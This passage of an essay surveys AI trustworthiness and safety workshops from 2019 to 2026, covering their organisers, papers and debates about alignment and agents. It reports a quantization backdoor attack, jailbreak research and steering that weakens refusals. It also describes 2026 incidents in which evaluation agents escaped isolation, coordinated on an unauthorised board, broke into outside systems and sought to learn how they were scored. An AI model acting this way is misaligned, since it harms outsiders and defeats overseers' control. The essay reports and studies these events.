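The full paper appeared in May 2024, the month of the workshop. The formula raises whatever reward the user supplies, so a badly chosen reward leads to the same reward hacking that worried the 2019 organisers, and a malicious one could make a model more harmful. Methods that act while a model is running have since become a larger subject. The 2026 workshop gave "inference-time safety and monitoring" its own heading and accepted papers on alignment without retraining.

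### Longer lists in 2025 and 2026

ICLR's *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications* workshop took place in Singapore on 28 April 2025. It paid more attention to products in use, and three of its seven organizers worked at the software company Adobe. Its eight topics included error correction, regulation and "guardrails" (filters and rules around a model). The organizers were Micah Goldblum, Ramasuri Narayanam, Bang An, Soumyabrata Pal, Martin Pawelczyk, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Shiv Kumar Saini. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Reza Shokri and Shayne Longpre.

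The organisers chose eight of the papers for talks. One described a practical attack on GGUF, a popular format for compressing models. An attacker can publish a model that behaves well in full precision but misbehaves once a user compresses it, so the original may pass a safety test that the compressed version would fail.

*The Jailbreak Tax* showed that tests that count successful jailbreaks can overstate how much useful help an attacker gets. A jailbreak is a prompt or other technique that gets a model to answer something it should refuse. The researchers trained models to refuse mathematics questions, whose answers they could check, and then tried eight jailbreaks. All eight got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

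Some papers had no obvious connection with trust. One of the eight talks was about helping models handle parts of words, and a poster in ICLR's programme was titled *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. Such work may eventually help people understand models, but the list of properties is so broad that it excludes very little.

In 2026 *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* accepted 20 papers for short talks and 124 as posters. Lily Weng, Nghia Hoang, Tengfei Ma, Jake Snell, Francesco Croce, Chandan Singh, Subarna Tripathi and Lam Nguyen organised the workshop. They wanted developers to build trustworthiness properties into models from the start, across text, images, audio and other data, instead of repairing finished models. The keynote speakers included Mihaela van der Schaar on changes over time and Fernanda Viégas on showing users how a chatbot represents them.

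### Purpose and trade-offs

The main objection is that a system can have all the listed properties and still do the wrong thing. A lending model could resist tampering, protect personal data, treat groups equally and explain its decisions while persuading people to take loans they can't repay. Its owner may have intended this. To call the system unsafe, one has to say what it should be for, which can't be determined by measuring its robustness or privacy.

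Treating trustworthiness as a set of model properties can cover at least some questions of purpose, by making them further properties to test. The call for papers for the 2024 foundation-model workshop included questions about human values, and the abstract of *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* included the alignment of an agent's long-term goals with its user's intentions. Two of the 2026 posters were on reward hacking, and another measured how prone agents are to misaligned behaviour. But testing whether a model follows its user's intentions still requires somebody to state them, and it gives no guidance on what to do when they are bad.

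The properties can also conflict. DecodingTrust, a set of tests by Boxin Wang, Bo Li and others, scored GPT models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. GPT-4 generally did better than GPT-3.5 on ordinary tests but was easier to mislead with malicious prompts, apparently because it followed instructions more closely. The work won a cybersecurity prize from the US National Security Agency, and a technical director quoted in NSA's *12th Annual Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winners* praised it for providing "essential metrics". The metrics alone don't determine which model to choose, because the choice depends on whether strangers will be able to send it prompts.

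The organisers of a second Kigali workshop, ICLR's *trustml unlimited* (2023), did ask whether limited data and computing power force trade-offs between aspects of trustworthiness, and how new algorithms might avoid them. Researchers have continued to find conflicts. *The Rogue Scalpel*, a 2026 workshop poster, reported that activation steering, which controls a model by changing its internal signals, can weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests. The call for that 2026 workshop had encouraged the use of interpretability for control.

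Ditto shows that a good method can sometimes improve two properties together. Where no such method exists, somebody has to decide which property matters more in a particular use, and none of the six calls includes a way to do so. This gap is smaller than the missing purpose, because measuring the properties at least shows how much of one is lost by favoring another.

### The people and where the series went

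The same researchers often return in different roles. The table covers the six workshops above and five related ones: the 2022 NeurIPS workshop, NeurIPS's *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents* (2024), NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models* (2025), ICLR's *Agents in the Wild* (2026) and a 2026 workshop at KDD, a data-mining conference.

| Person | Organiser | Speaker or panellist |
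|---|---|---|
| Dawn Song | ICLR 2021, NeurIPS 2024, ICLR 2026 (agents) | |
| Bo Li | ICLR 2021, NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023, NeurIPS 2024 | ICLR 2024, ICLR 2026 (agents) |
| Cihang Xie | ICLR 2021, ICLR 2024 | |
| Chaowei Xiao | NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2024, KDD 2026 | ICLR 2024 |
| Yulia Tsvetkov | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2023 |
| Diyi Yang | | ICLR 2023, NeurIPS 2025 |
| Sanmi Koyejo | ICLR 2023 | NeurIPS 2025 |
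| He He | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2023 |
| Himabindu Lakkaraju | ICLR 2025 | ICLR 2023 |
| Nanyun Peng | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2026 (Principled Design) |
| Francesco Croce | ICLR 2026 (Principled Design) | ICLR 2021 |

Croce presented RobustBench in 2021 and helped to organise *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* in 2026. Song and Li have moved towards agents. In 2026 Song co-organised a workshop on the safety of agents in real use, and Li joined its panel on *The Future of Safe and Secure Agents*. The workshop's description as the first dedicated venue for this subject is hard to accept without qualification, since Song and Li had helped to run the 2024 NeurIPS workshop on safe and trustworthy agents.

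Both 2024 workshops continued at other conferences. ICML's *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2025) was the second in its series, and Xinyu Yang (2025) opened it on 19 July. Only three of its twelve organisers, Yao, Bansal and Deng, had also organised the first. In the new call, the organisers described models as advancing towards artificial general intelligence or even superintelligence, whereas the first call had mentioned superhuman ability only as a topic for discussion.

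Several of the 2024 organisers and speakers, including Xie and Tsvetkov, also co-wrote a long survey with the same title as the workshop, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2025), in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The survey describes a reliable model as robust, calibrated and safe, and a responsible one as fair, private and transparent. Safety, which was the subject of the whole 2019 workshop, is one of these six properties.

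The security workshop moved to KDD, which scheduled it for August 2026 in Jeju, South Korea. Four of the seven organisers, including Xiao, came from the 2024 team. The topics in KDD's *Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) still begin with attacks and defences but now include value alignment, whether people can control a model, and the risks of several agents working together.

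## Safety among people and in action: workshops of 2025 and 2026

Whether people can control a model depends partly on the people, and how much harm an agent can do depends partly on the accounts and software it can reach. Tests of a model alone miss both factors. The 2025 workshop *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* covered the people, and the 2026 workshop *Agents in the Wild* covered agents' actions.

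### Alignment in two directions

The ICLR workshop *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* took place in Singapore on 28 April 2025. It had fifteen organisers, nearly twice as many as the chairs now allow. Hua Shen, who initiated the workshop, is listed first, followed by Ziqiao Ma, Reshmi Ghosh and Tiffany Knearem, who had worked with Shen on the literature review behind it. The organisers also included Dawn Song and Diyi Yang, both regulars at the trustworthiness workshops.

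The organisers saw alignment as a continuing process in which people and AI systems adapt to each other. They objected to treating it as a one-way job in which developers work out what people want and fit the model to it. The first direction, aligning AI to humans, covers how people specify what they want and how developers train, steer and customise a system to match. The second, aligning humans to AI, covers how people learn to understand a system, criticise it, work with it and adapt to it. If a hospital uses a program to read X-rays, retraining the program because it misses small fractures belongs to the first direction, and teaching the doctors which fractures it tends to miss belongs to the second.

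For their review, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for systematic reviews, to narrow 34,213 publications to 411. The papers dated from January 2019 to January 2024 and came mainly from machine learning, natural language processing and human-computer interaction. Thirteen researchers then classified them by subject.

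Shen and colleagues found that researchers used words such as "intentions" and "preferences" interchangeably, so they set out six possible goals of alignment and the difficulties with each:

| Goal | What the system does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What a person tells it to do | Nobody can spell out everything that matters |
| Intentions | What the person means it to do | The person may be misinformed or mean harm |
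| Preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | People prefer some things that harm them, and preferences adapt to circumstances |
| Desires | What the person would want if rational and informed | Researchers have to correct the preferences they observe |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Serving one person's interests may wrong somebody else |
| Values | What people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it | Somebody has to choose the values, and somebody has to choose who chooses |

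They adopted the last goal and wanted systems to reflect the differing values of everyone the systems affect, including people who never use them. To see which values researchers had studied, they listed 69 values, based largely on a psychological theory by Shalom Schwartz. None of the papers dealt with loyalty or protecting the environment.

A later version, *Position* (2025), appeared at NeurIPS as an argument that researchers should say explicitly what they mean by alignment.

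### The Singapore programme

Been Kim, Frauke Kreuter, Hung-yi Lee, Brad Myers, Dan Bohus, Pavel Izmailov and Richard Ngo gave the keynotes. They were a more mixed group than earlier safety workshops had invited. Kreuter is a statistician and, according to ICLR's *Keynote 2* (2025), was president of the American Association for Public Opinion Research. Myers directs the Human-Computer Interaction Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Izmailov was then at Anthropic and, according to ICLR's *Keynote 6* (2025), had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team. Kreuter, Izmailov and Ngo also sat on a panel with Tammy Masterson.

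The workshop received more than 100 submissions, and four of the organisers, Shen, Yang Li, Joyce Chai and Antoine Bosselut, presented the paper awards. One accepted paper, an example of work in both directions, introduced LVLM-Aided Visual Alignment, a method for small image classifiers in fields where experts know which parts of an image the classifier should rely on. MLO Lab's *Our paper on bidirectional human-AI visual alignment is out* (2025) summarises the method.

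Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise a skin disease partly from the rulers that doctors place next to suspicious spots. It may score well on photographs from the same clinic and fail elsewhere. A dermatologist could correct it by marking the relevant area in thousands of pictures, but this would take too long. In the new method, a large model that handles both images and text describes the classifier's behaviour in ordinary language, so the expert can find out about the rulers. The expert replies with a general instruction, such as to ignore objects beside the skin. The large model turns this into feedback on individual images, which the researchers use to correct the classifier.

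The lab reports better performance with less need for detailed feedback. The paper suited this workshop because the expert both corrects the classifier and learns something about it. But the expert sees the classifier only through a second model, which can also make mistakes.

### Who adapts to whom?

The best evidence for the second direction is that systems often behave differently in use than their developers expect. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which explanations that AI developers considered effective did not help people find a system's errors in practice. They also cite research in which writing with an AI assistant changed how people wrote and how they thought about writing. If using a system changes what people want from it, a design based on their earlier wishes goes out of date.

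But the same evidence supports the objection that people may adapt to a system's faults, or to the interests of the company that makes it. The household robot from the 2019 workshop, for example, woke its owner so that it could correctly predict a wish for coffee. If the owner gave up sleeping in, the two would agree about coffee, but only because the owner had adapted to the robot's fault.

Agreement is therefore a poor measure of success, as a simple model shows. Let a person's opinion on some question be h and the system's a, and let each move part of the way towards the other at every exchange:

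h′ = h + α(a − h)

a′ = a + β(h − a)

Each exchange multiplies the gap between them by 1 − α − β. If α and β are positive and add up to less than 1, the two opinions converge on

(βh₀ + αa₀)/(α + β),

where h₀ and a₀ are the starting points. Suppose the person starts at 0 and the system at 10. If the person moves a tenth of the way each time and the system three tenths, they end up at 2.5. If the rates are the other way round, they end up at 7.5. The gap closes at the same speed in both cases, so a researcher who measured only the gap could not tell who had given way. Nor is 2.5 always the better result, since the system may know more about the question than the person does. To judge the outcome, the researcher needs some standard that the exchange itself has not shifted.

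The organisers answer this in their definition of the second direction, which puts understanding and criticising AI before adapting to it. Shen and colleagues want people to be able to recognise risky behaviour in a system they are using and stop it. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of faults, because a doctor who knows what the X-ray program misses is less likely to start missing the same things. It is a weaker answer to the problem of the makers' interests, because the company decides what its users can see and change, and teaching them to be critical does not give them access. Choosing values as the goal avoids relying on preferences that the system may have shaped, but people's values can shift too.

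*Co-Alignment* (2025), a later paper that tested mutual adaptation, also leaves this problem open. It reports a 46% improvement in how well the partners worked together and a 23% gain in robustness under unfamiliar conditions. The human partners were simulated, so the results show only that the method can work with programs that adapt as the researchers assumed. The method limits how far the system may shift its partner, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the paper acknowledges that this does not settle how much influence over human thinking is acceptable.

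### Coevolution, and the move to CHI

A day earlier, in the same city, another team of fifteen had held the *Human-AI Coevolution* workshop. Yang belonged to both teams. The workshop focused on the feedback loops that develop when people and AI systems adapt to each other over a long time, from one person working with one system up to institutions such as health care and criminal justice. Its seven subject areas included how AI influences the way groups reach a consensus and how long-term use affects people's decisions (ICLR, 2025).

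The two workshops overlapped a good deal, but the coevolution team mostly wanted to find out what happens as people and AI coevolve, whereas the bidirectional team wanted methods for reaching a particular result. The bidirectional workshop's ICLR abstract concentrated mainly on the first direction, with machine learning techniques that let AI systems change in response to people, such as reinforcement learning and interactive learning. Although its title did not mention alignment, the coevolution workshop was in some ways the better place for a study of how AI affects its users.

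The second direction got more attention at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, where over 100 people filled the room for a session in 2025. In *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) proposed a three-hour workshop for 30 to 50 people at CHI 2026, in Barcelona in April, with a separate machine learning workshop to follow. Groups would map problems and draft short papers during the session, and one question was how people can keep their agency when they work with AI. The research they cited included a 2023 paper, *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views*.

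Four of the eleven organisers of the CHI workshop worked at Google, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. One of them, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, was also due to give a keynote, which ICLR's rules would not have allowed. Researchers at these companies are worth including because they know the products and can sometimes change them. But a group that studies whether people are adapting to the interests of AI companies also needs members who do not work for one.

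### Why treat agents separately?

*Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond* took place in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026. Its eight organisers were Dawn Song, Yujin Potter and Zhun Wang of Berkeley, Chenguang Wang, Nicholas Crispino, Kyle Montgomery and Vincent Siu of UC Santa Cruz, and Ruoxi Jia of Virginia Tech. The provisional programme had eight invited talks, six short talks on selected papers and a panel. The workshop's site (Workshop on Agents in the Wild, 2026) lists speakers and panellists from universities, from companies such as Amazon, Scale AI and Google DeepMind, and from two organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, LawZero and the Center for AI Safety.

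The organisers argued in their abstract that agents differ from other AI systems because they "act autonomously and make irreversible real-world decisions". An agent may send an email or delete files before anyone sees its mistake, whereas somebody usually reads a chatbot's bad answer before anything happens.

More steps make this worse. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in one of every thousand actions. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a 500-action task is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. A supervisor who checked every action and caught nine in ten mistakes would reduce this to about 5%, but checking 500 actions removes much of the reason for using an agent. Checking only the irreversible actions would take less work, provided someone can identify them in advance. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that has misunderstood its task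 may make the same mistake fifty times in one run and none in the next.

The organisers' list of topics only partly supports their argument. Five of the twelve are familiar subjects applied to agents: alignment, security and privacy, hallucination, interpretability and fairness. Much of this work would also have suited *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, held the next day. The topics that depend most on action are computer use by agents, coordination among several agents, safety over long tasks, and the systems and infrastructure that agents run on. Testing a model's answers is least informative for these topics, because the same model can be harmless with read-only access and dangerous with an administrator's password.

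The workshop drew 235 submissions, more than twice the roughly 100 that the bidirectional workshop received a year earlier. The organisers expected over 800 people to attend.

The organisers gave both figures when they proposed a second edition for ICML 2026 in Seoul. The abstract in ICML's *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild* refers to "the success of the first workshop", but ICML accepted the proposal by 1 April, more than three weeks before the first workshop met, so the success was in attracting papers. Three of the original organisers, Chenguang Wang, Montgomery and Zhun Wang, stayed on, and five others joined them, including Xinyun Chen, who had helped to organise the 2021 workshop on security and safety. The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild (2026) announced Yoshua Bengio, Song, Jiantao Jiao and Ce Zhang as speakers and kept the same twelve topics.

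The main addition was to the argument, where the organisers now pointed to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people had used to set up agent-only communities with very little human supervision. They expected weaknesses in single agents to have larger effects in these communities, and new problems to come from agents working together.

### False beliefs and unfair treatment

Another Rio workshop, *Agentic AI in the Wild*, was about the reliability of agents. ICLR's programme lists it for 27 April, but the workshop's site gives the 26th. Grigorios Chrysos, Sharon Li, Etsuko Ishii, Sean Xuefeng Du and Katia Sycara organised it. The speakers were Song, Florian Buettner, Hamed Hassani, Stefano Soatto, James Zou and Mohan Kankanhalli. The bidirectional workshop's paper on image classifiers came from Buettner's lab.

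*Agentic AI in the Wild* (ICLR 2026) started from hallucination, which it defined as output inconsistent with facts or with the user's intent. The organisers wanted ways to detect it, to measure a model's uncertainty and to involve people when a model is unsure. An agent with the wrong date for a flight, for example, will book a hotel for the wrong night. But correcting such errors will not stop an agent that has been told it lacks permission and acts anyway. The definition covers some of these cases because it includes the user's intent, but a definition that broad applies to almost any failure.

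*Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems* met on the same day as *Agents in the Wild*. Its eight organisers included Zeyu Tang, Golnoosh Farnadi and Sanmi Koyejo. They argued that the usual methods for measuring fairness were designed for systems that make predictions and no longer suffice. With a lending model, for instance, one can compare approval rates between groups, but an agent that negotiates a loan for a customer makes many small choices that no single approval rate captures, such as which banks to approach and when to stop bargaining.

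The fairness organisers also asked whose interests an alignment procedure represents, which is close to the question of values in Shen and colleagues' review. The fairness workshop therefore covered both people and agents more fully than any other Rio workshop.

### The break-ins of 2026

A real incident soon tested the case for studying agents separately. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, so their behaviour is related to reward hacking.

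*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

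These cases support the main claim of *Agents in the Wild*. The agents' actions harmed outsiders, and the Hugging Face case involved coordination among agents, which the organisers had listed as a topic months before. A test of the models' answers alone would have been unlikely to detect the harm. The Anthropic cases also give the hallucination workshop some support, since a false belief about the surroundings played a part. But the models gave too little weight to the evidence they had against that belief, so better information alone might not have stopped them.

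The bidirectional view explains less, though it does apply to the testers, who trusted the isolation of their own systems too much. It also requires counting people who are harmed by a system they never use, which describes Hugging Face's position well.

All these incidents happened in tests where the agents' job was to attack computers. They show that capable agents can leave a test and do real damage, but they are weak evidence of how often an agent that books travel or files invoices would do anything similar.

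### Model, setting or user?

To find the source of such harm, researchers would have to repeat the same task while changing one thing at a time: the model, then its access and what it is told about its surroundings, then its human instructions and supervision. Investigators cannot do this after the event because they have only the one combination that occurred.

Even a complete experiment might not give a single main cause. Imagine these results, in break-ins to outside systems per 100 runs:

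| | Network sealed off | Network open by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 0 | 0 |
| Reckless model | 0 | 10 |

Sealing the network would prevent all ten break-ins, and so would using the careful model. Each cause accounts for all the harm, so it makes no sense to ask which contributed more. The Anthropic cases look like the bottom-right corner of this table, with both a configuration error and a reckless model. Both need fixing, since a tester will sooner or later misconfigure another network and no developer can be sure that a model is careful.

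Gray Swan's and Vaid's research on cheating shows that the model and the setting both matter, but neither experiment varied the users. To study the users' effect, researchers would need to give the same agents, with the same access, to people who differ in how clearly they give instructions and how closely they check the work. They would also have to follow those people for months, because supervisors who have seen an agent succeed a hundred times may stop checking. The bidirectional and coevolution workshops set out to study this kind of adaptation, but here the agents' mistakes can be permanent.
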